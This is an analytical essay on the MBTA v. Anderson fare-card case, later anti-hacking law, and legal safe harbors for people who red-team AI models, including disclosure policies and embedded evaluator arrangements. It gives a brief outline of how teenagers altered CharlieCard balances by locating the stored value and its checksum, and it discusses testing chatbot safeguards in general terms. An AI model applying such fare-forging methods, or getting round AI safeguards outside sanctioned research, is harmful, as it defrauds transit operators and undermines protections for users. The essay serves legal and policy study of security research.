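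O'Toole's reading is more convincing than Woodlock's because it accounts for the whole sentence, while Woodlock focused on how broad a single word was. O'Toole also had several rounds of written argument to work from, and Woodlock did not. Still, O'Toole was only predicting the outcome of a trial, and he said his reading was "not a definitive resolution" of what the statute meant.

O'Toole also saw a "substantial question" about the required $5,000 loss. He said the talk might lead to that much forgery, but the MBTA had shown only that this was possible. This doubt alone would not have defeated the claim, because damage to a government computer used for national security could satisfy the requirement instead. Woodlock had accepted that alternative, and O'Toole did not discuss it.

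The other factors did not change the result. On irreparable harm, O'Toole said it was unclear what the students would reveal and how damaging it would be. He thought the publicity might have made harm less likely than when the talk was still to come, and he was unsure whether money could compensate the MBTA for any loss. He found the balance of harms hard to assess, which counted against the MBTA because it had the burden of proof. He called the public interest "a wash" because the public had an interest both in protecting the fare system, whose losses riders and taxpayers would bear, and in "frank debate and truth-telling about weaknesses in public systems".

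O'Toole said the facts behind the accusation of free rides might show some illegal behavior, but the MBTA had not shown a violation of the CFAA. Theft or property damage under state law could not support the order the MBTA wanted from a federal court.

O'Toole denied the injunction and dissolved the restraining order about three days early. By his count, the order would have lasted until Friday, August 22, because federal rules exclude weekends when counting such short periods. He had pointed this out at the start of the hearing, which ended at 12:49 p.m. Both sides had assumed that the order would expire at 1:30 that afternoon.

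O'Toole deliberately left the First Amendment out of his decision. Judges normally avoid constitutional questions when they can decide a case on other grounds, and he said that he could resolve this one "without resort to constitutional principles at this stage". EFF's press release that day said he had lifted "an unconstitutional gag order", but that was EFF's opinion, and he had not ruled on it. The media critic Dan Kennedy was more accurate when he called the result "not much of a victory for the First Amendment", a comment quoted by adamg (2008) in *Judge lifts gag order against those MIT students*, a post on a Boston news site.

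### The settlement

The lawsuit continued for another seven weeks, until the MBTA dismissed it on October 7 "with prejudice and without costs", according to The Tech's *MIT Responds to Students; MBTA Drops Federal Case* (2008). This meant that the MBTA could not bring the same claims again and that neither side had to pay the other's court costs. Because the case ended by agreement, no higher court reviewed either judge's reading of the CFAA.

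The students met the MBTA's technical staff on October 21, but the two sides did not announce the settlement until December 22. Granick said scheduling a joint announcement had taken two months, according to Computerwoche's *With lawsuit settled, hackers now working with MBTA* (McMillan, 2008). In EFF's version of the announcement, the parties agreed to work together on improvements that were as simple and inexpensive as possible. Grabauskas, the general manager who had expected to dismiss the students' claims, praised their "cooperative spirit". Anderson told McMillan that this should have happened from the start. He also told SC Magazine, in *MBTA dismisses lawsuit against MIT students*, that he thought the MBTA was carrying out the students' plan for the repairs.

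### The 2023 hack

On August 10, 2023, fifteen years to the day after the MIT students were due to speak, Boston-area teenagers Matty Harris, Zack Bertocchi, Scott Campbell and Noah Gibson gave a talk at DEF CON about hacking the CharlieCard. In the announcement, DEF CON's *Boston Infinite Money Glitch* (2023), they promised to explain how they had earned "free rides for life", at least until the MBTA fixed the system. The wording closely resembled the 2008 advertisement, but this time the MBTA did not sue.

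Harris had read about the 2008 case on Wikipedia and at first wanted only to repeat the students' work on the CharlieTicket. In an interview with the Boston public radio station GBH, *Four teens hacked the MBTA for free rides* (2023), he and Campbell described how the group moved on to the CharlieCard. They copied a card's data, added a little money, copied the data again and compared the two versions to find where the balance was stored. They then worked out the checksum, which let them set the balance to any amount up to about $300.

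They had broken the card that the MIT students had only claimed to break. They could do this because the card still stored its own balance, without the central record that the students had recommended in 2008. The MBTA may have made smaller repairs since then, but Harris was surprised to find the system "kind of exactly the same way it was 15 years ago".

Harris said the 2008 case had made the group "a little bit less terrified", and Campbell called it "a very large piece of case law". That overstated the weight of a provisional ruling in a case that never reached trial. The MBTA's memory of the affair probably protected the group more. Campbell said that suing the MIT students had been "a PR disaster" for the agency, and credited its new chief information security officer, Scott Margolis, with a friendlier approach to researchers. But Campbell still considered the law "a gray area". Bobby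 Rauch, another researcher who had recently found a way to clone the cards, hired a lawyer, knowing that the MBTA had sued people for such work.

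## Security-research law since 2008 and the case for protecting AI red-teaming

Congress amended the CFAA five weeks after O'Toole's ruling, with the changes taking effect on September 26, 2008, according to the Department of Justice's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, a chapter of its guidance on computer crime. Congress renumbered the "transmission" provision but kept its wording. The text in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (2008) matches the version a federal appeals court quoted a year earlier and still contains the comma the students' lawyers relied on. A lawyer defending a conference speaker today could therefore use O'Toole's reading, though no other judge has to adopt it.

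Another amendment would have weakened the MBTA's case. Woodlock had accepted that the agency's antiterrorism cameras brought it under the provision on government computers. In August 2008 that provision covered computers serving any "government entity" in justice, national defense or national security, but it now covers only those serving the federal government in these areas. A transit agency suing now would probably have to prove the $5,000 loss, which O'Toole doubted the MBTA could do.

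### Access to computers and the 2022 charging policy

The Supreme Court made a larger change in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a license plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. According to The Federal Docket's *DOJ releases updated charging policy* (2022), the Court held that the CFAA's access provisions do not cover people who are entitled to see data but look at it for a forbidden purpose. The decision binds every court in the country, in civil suits as well as prosecutions. But the justices left open whether a contract can put data off limits, or only a technical barrier such as a password.

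In May 2022 the Department of Justice directed federal prosecutors, for the first time, not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. The department defined such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to improve security. The policy still appears to be in force, though the department can withdraw it without asking Congress. CyberScoop, a news site, cited it in 2026 as a precedent for protecting AI researchers.

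The 2022 policy would not have helped the MIT students. Detective Sullivan told them they would not be prosecuted, but the MBTA sued them four days later. JD Supra's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy* notes that the policy has no effect on civil liability. EFF's *DOJ's New CFAA Policy Is a Good Start* (2022) criticized this limit and added that state anti-hacking laws, some broader than the CFAA, remained a threat.

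### The position of an AI tester

Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it misbehave. Suppose a researcher has a paid account with an AI company whose usage policy forbids trying to get harmful material out of its chatbot. She tries anyway, to test the safeguards, and finds that they fail for a whole category of requests. She wants to publish a description of the flaw and its frequency but withhold the inputs that expose it, much as the students meant to withhold the checksum method.

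She has at least as strong a legal position on publishing as the students had. Under O'Toole's reading, telling readers about the flaw is not a "transmission", and an order forbidding her to publish would face the same First Amendment objections that Cohn raised in Boston.

The same reading helps her less with the testing itself. The students' lawyers argued that Congress meant sending something to a computer, and a person typing requests into a chatbot does that. She would have to rely instead on the statute's requirement of damage. She would probably win on that point, because a model that gives a harmful answer still runs and its data are unchanged. Her defense would be weaker if her tests had altered the company's data or slowed the service for other customers.

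*Van Buren* should protect her from most claims about access, because the service was open to her, even though she used it for a purpose the company prohibits. Her position would be weaker if the company closed her account and she opened another under a different name. The company could then argue that it had shut her out altogether and that she knew it.

The researcher agreed to the usage policy and broke it, so the company could still sue her for breach of contract without invoking the CFAA. O'Toole's ruling would help her little, because it concerned only the CFAA and the company could bring a contract claim in state court. The company might struggle to prove that her tests had cost it much, but she would still have to pay a lawyer.

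The company could also close a researcher's account. The First Amendment restrains the government, including its courts, but does not require a private company to keep a customer. For many researchers, losing the account would hurt more than a lawsuit they could win, because they need it for other work. The students in MBTA v. Anderson had a hearing, though a hurried one, and a second judge lifted the order ten days later, whereas a suspended researcher may not even learn why the company closed the account.

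Copyright law adds a further risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) lets companies sue people who get around technical locks on copyrighted works, which can include software. The US Copyright Office reviews requests for exemptions every three years. Security researchers already had one when Jonathan Weiss petitioned in 2023 for another to cover research into bias in generative AI. The office recommended against it in October 2024, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, agreed.

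The office did not dispute the value of the research, but it concluded that the obstacles the researchers described came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption from Section 1201 would not change. This conclusion was narrow but correct, because a company can suspend an account without relying on copyright law. The next round of exemptions is due in October 2027.

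### The 2024 safe-harbor proposal

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, a group of 23 researchers in AI, security and law, asked AI companies to give up some of this control voluntarily. They wanted companies to offer two safe harbors, which are promises not to act against researchers who follow stated conditions. One would protect researchers from lawsuits and the other from losing their accounts.

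The 2024 paper "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" compared the policies of seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta already promised some legal protection, but only for research on traditional security problems such as unauthorized access to accounts, not for getting a model to produce hate speech or misinformation. Meta and Anthropic also kept "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. OpenAI extended its promise to "academic model safety research" after seeing a draft of the paper. Cohere permitted stress testing as long as researchers reported the results, but made no explicit legal promise.

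Longpre and colleagues found an appeals process for suspended accounts at only three of the seven companies: OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing work in the public interest, but withheld most of the details to protect people's anonymity. They did describe the case of an artist who showed that Midjourney's image generator had what he called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney suspended him repeatedly, without warning or explanation. Longpre and colleagues estimated that such suspensions, without refunds, quickly cost hundreds of dollars.

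The comparison of policies is solid for early 2024. The evidence on how those policies affected researchers is weaker, because it came from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. They acknowledged that this left out people who had been too worried to start. They also gave no example of an AI company suing a tester. The closest was OpenAI's allegation, made in its defense against the New York Times's copyright lawsuit, that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT to gather evidence. On this evidence, the tester in the example has more reason to fear losing her account than being sued.

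The paper does not cite *MBTA v. Anderson*, and neither does the Knight First Amendment Institute's post *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, in which eight of the paper's authors released an open letter on the proposal. The paper does mention other legal threats against security researchers, including a 2001 dispute over music copy protection. Omitting the Boston case weakens the argument little, because O'Toole ruled on a talk and the paper mostly deals with what happens before anyone gives one.

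The proposed legal safe harbor would commit a company not to sue or threaten anyone who did good-faith research under its disclosure policy. The company would treat the research as "authorized" under the CFAA, make no DMCA claim, and waive any terms of use that prohibited the work. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith. An outside standard would decide what counted as good faith, so the company could not withdraw its promise just because a researcher had embarrassed it.

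In return, researchers would test only the systems the policy covered, avoid harming users or disrupting services, and stop as soon as they came across other people's private data. They would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

That last condition would have been a problem for the MIT students, who could not have given 90 days' notice even if they had written to the MBTA on the day they proposed their talk. They might have argued that they were withholding the "details" anyway, but the two sides never agreed on what that word covered. A disclosure policy that does not define it could lead to the same dispute.

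Longpre and colleagues suggested two ways to run the technical safe harbor, which covers researchers' accounts. Companies could let universities, nonprofits or a government research program approve researchers in advance, and each organization would answer for any misuse by the people it approved. Alternatively, companies could keep control of access but explain their suspensions, hear appeals under published rules and restore the accounts of good-faith researchers. An appendix combined the two. Researchers would register their plans beforehand, and the company would check a flagged account against the register before suspending it. Ideally, an impartial reviewer would hear any appeal, perhaps within 30 days.

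### The objection about misuse

Longpre and colleagues argued that malicious users could not gain protection by calling themselves researchers, because a safe harbor would depend on a person's conduct. If a later review found that someone had broken the law or the disclosure rules, that person would lose the protection, so malicious users would face the same legal threat as before. The safe harbor would not affect criminal liability either. In some places it is a crime to generate certain images even as a test, and Longpre and colleagues left that problem to governments.

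This reply works well for lawsuits, which always come after the event, but less well for account suspensions. A company suspends a user partly to stop harm that may be under way, and it gains little from learning a month later that the user was lying. Registering researchers in advance addresses much of this worry, but it could exclude some of them. One suggested criterion is whether the account belongs to someone at a recognized research institution. The four teenagers who broke the CharlieCard in 2023 would have failed it, and so might the artist whom Midjourney suspended.

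The authors conceded that the objections deserved more attention and that the trade-offs needed more evidence. The case for some screening has grown since then, because a flaw in a more capable model can do more damage, but it mostly concerns a small number of flaws. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, separates "security vulnerabilities" from "behavioral flaws" in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. A security vulnerability is one that nearly everyone agrees is undesirable, that malicious people could soon exploit to cause concrete harm, and that has a feasible technical fix. Transluce counts the most severe weaknesses in safeguards, such as those that would help with biological or cyber attacks, as security vulnerabilities and gives developers advance notice of them. It classifies most problems with a model's behavior as behavioral flaws.

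The distinction is useful because researchers customarily warn the owner first on the assumption that the owner can repair the flaw. The CharlieTicket's weakness fits Transluce's definition of a security vulnerability, since anyone with the method could have forged fares and Anderson said cheap software fixes existed. For a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users, which falls outside that definition, there may be no specific repair to wait for, and users can protect themselves better if they know about the problem.

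### What companies have adopted

Progress was slow at first. More than 350 people signed the open letter, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In a 2024 policy memo, the federation complained that few companies had kept a promise made at the White House in 2023 to encourage outside reports of flaws. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection.

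On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs programs for reporting security flaws to companies, introduced a standard safe harbor for AI research. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support researchers if third parties sue them. HackerOne's customer documentation, *Safe Harbor*, extends this to tests of a model's behavior and safeguards. It lists *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper on flaw disclosure by Longpre and another group of colleagues, as one of its influences.

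HackerOne's terms meet the main legal demands of the 2024 proposal. Under its guidance, a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith and cannot withdraw the protection retroactively. But the protection covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. Companies must also opt in to the AI safe harbor, whereas HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for conventional security research by default in new programs. Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but that alone does not mean it has adopted the AI safe harbor.

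The terms also contain no promise to keep a researcher's account open. If the company in the example had adopted them, the tester could expect it not to sue her over the tests, as long as she had followed its rules. The company could still suspend her account, and she would have no guaranteed appeal.

Companies and researchers also disagree about how long to wait before publishing. OpenAI aims to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days, and asks people not to share the details while it works on a fix. The wait therefore depends on the company's progress rather than a set number of days. The MBTA defended a similar version of responsible disclosure in 2008, but wanted a court to enforce it rather than simply requesting it.

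### Publication terms for invited evaluators

Since the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have also let selected outsiders work inside the companies. Because these evaluators are invited, they need not worry about usage policies or suspended accounts, but they do negotiate over what they may publish.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto the findings, but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

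The effect became clear three weeks later in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had kept the right to tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

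Anthropic's reason is serious, and METR saw material that no outside tester could have obtained. Still, readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. The students, by contrast, wanted to publish their supporting evidence and withhold only the key information.

An evaluator who signs such an agreement also gives up part of the protection the students had. The students had promised the transit police not to teach the attack, but had never given the MBTA a right to edit their slides. American courts are more willing to enforce a promise of confidentiality than to silence someone who made none. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not bar a source from suing newspapers for damages after they broke a promise not to name him.

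OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's September principles for outside assessors already included time to fix problems before publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project by a team of six. Apollo considers it essential that OpenAI agreed to let it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

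Those limits drew criticism at once. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.
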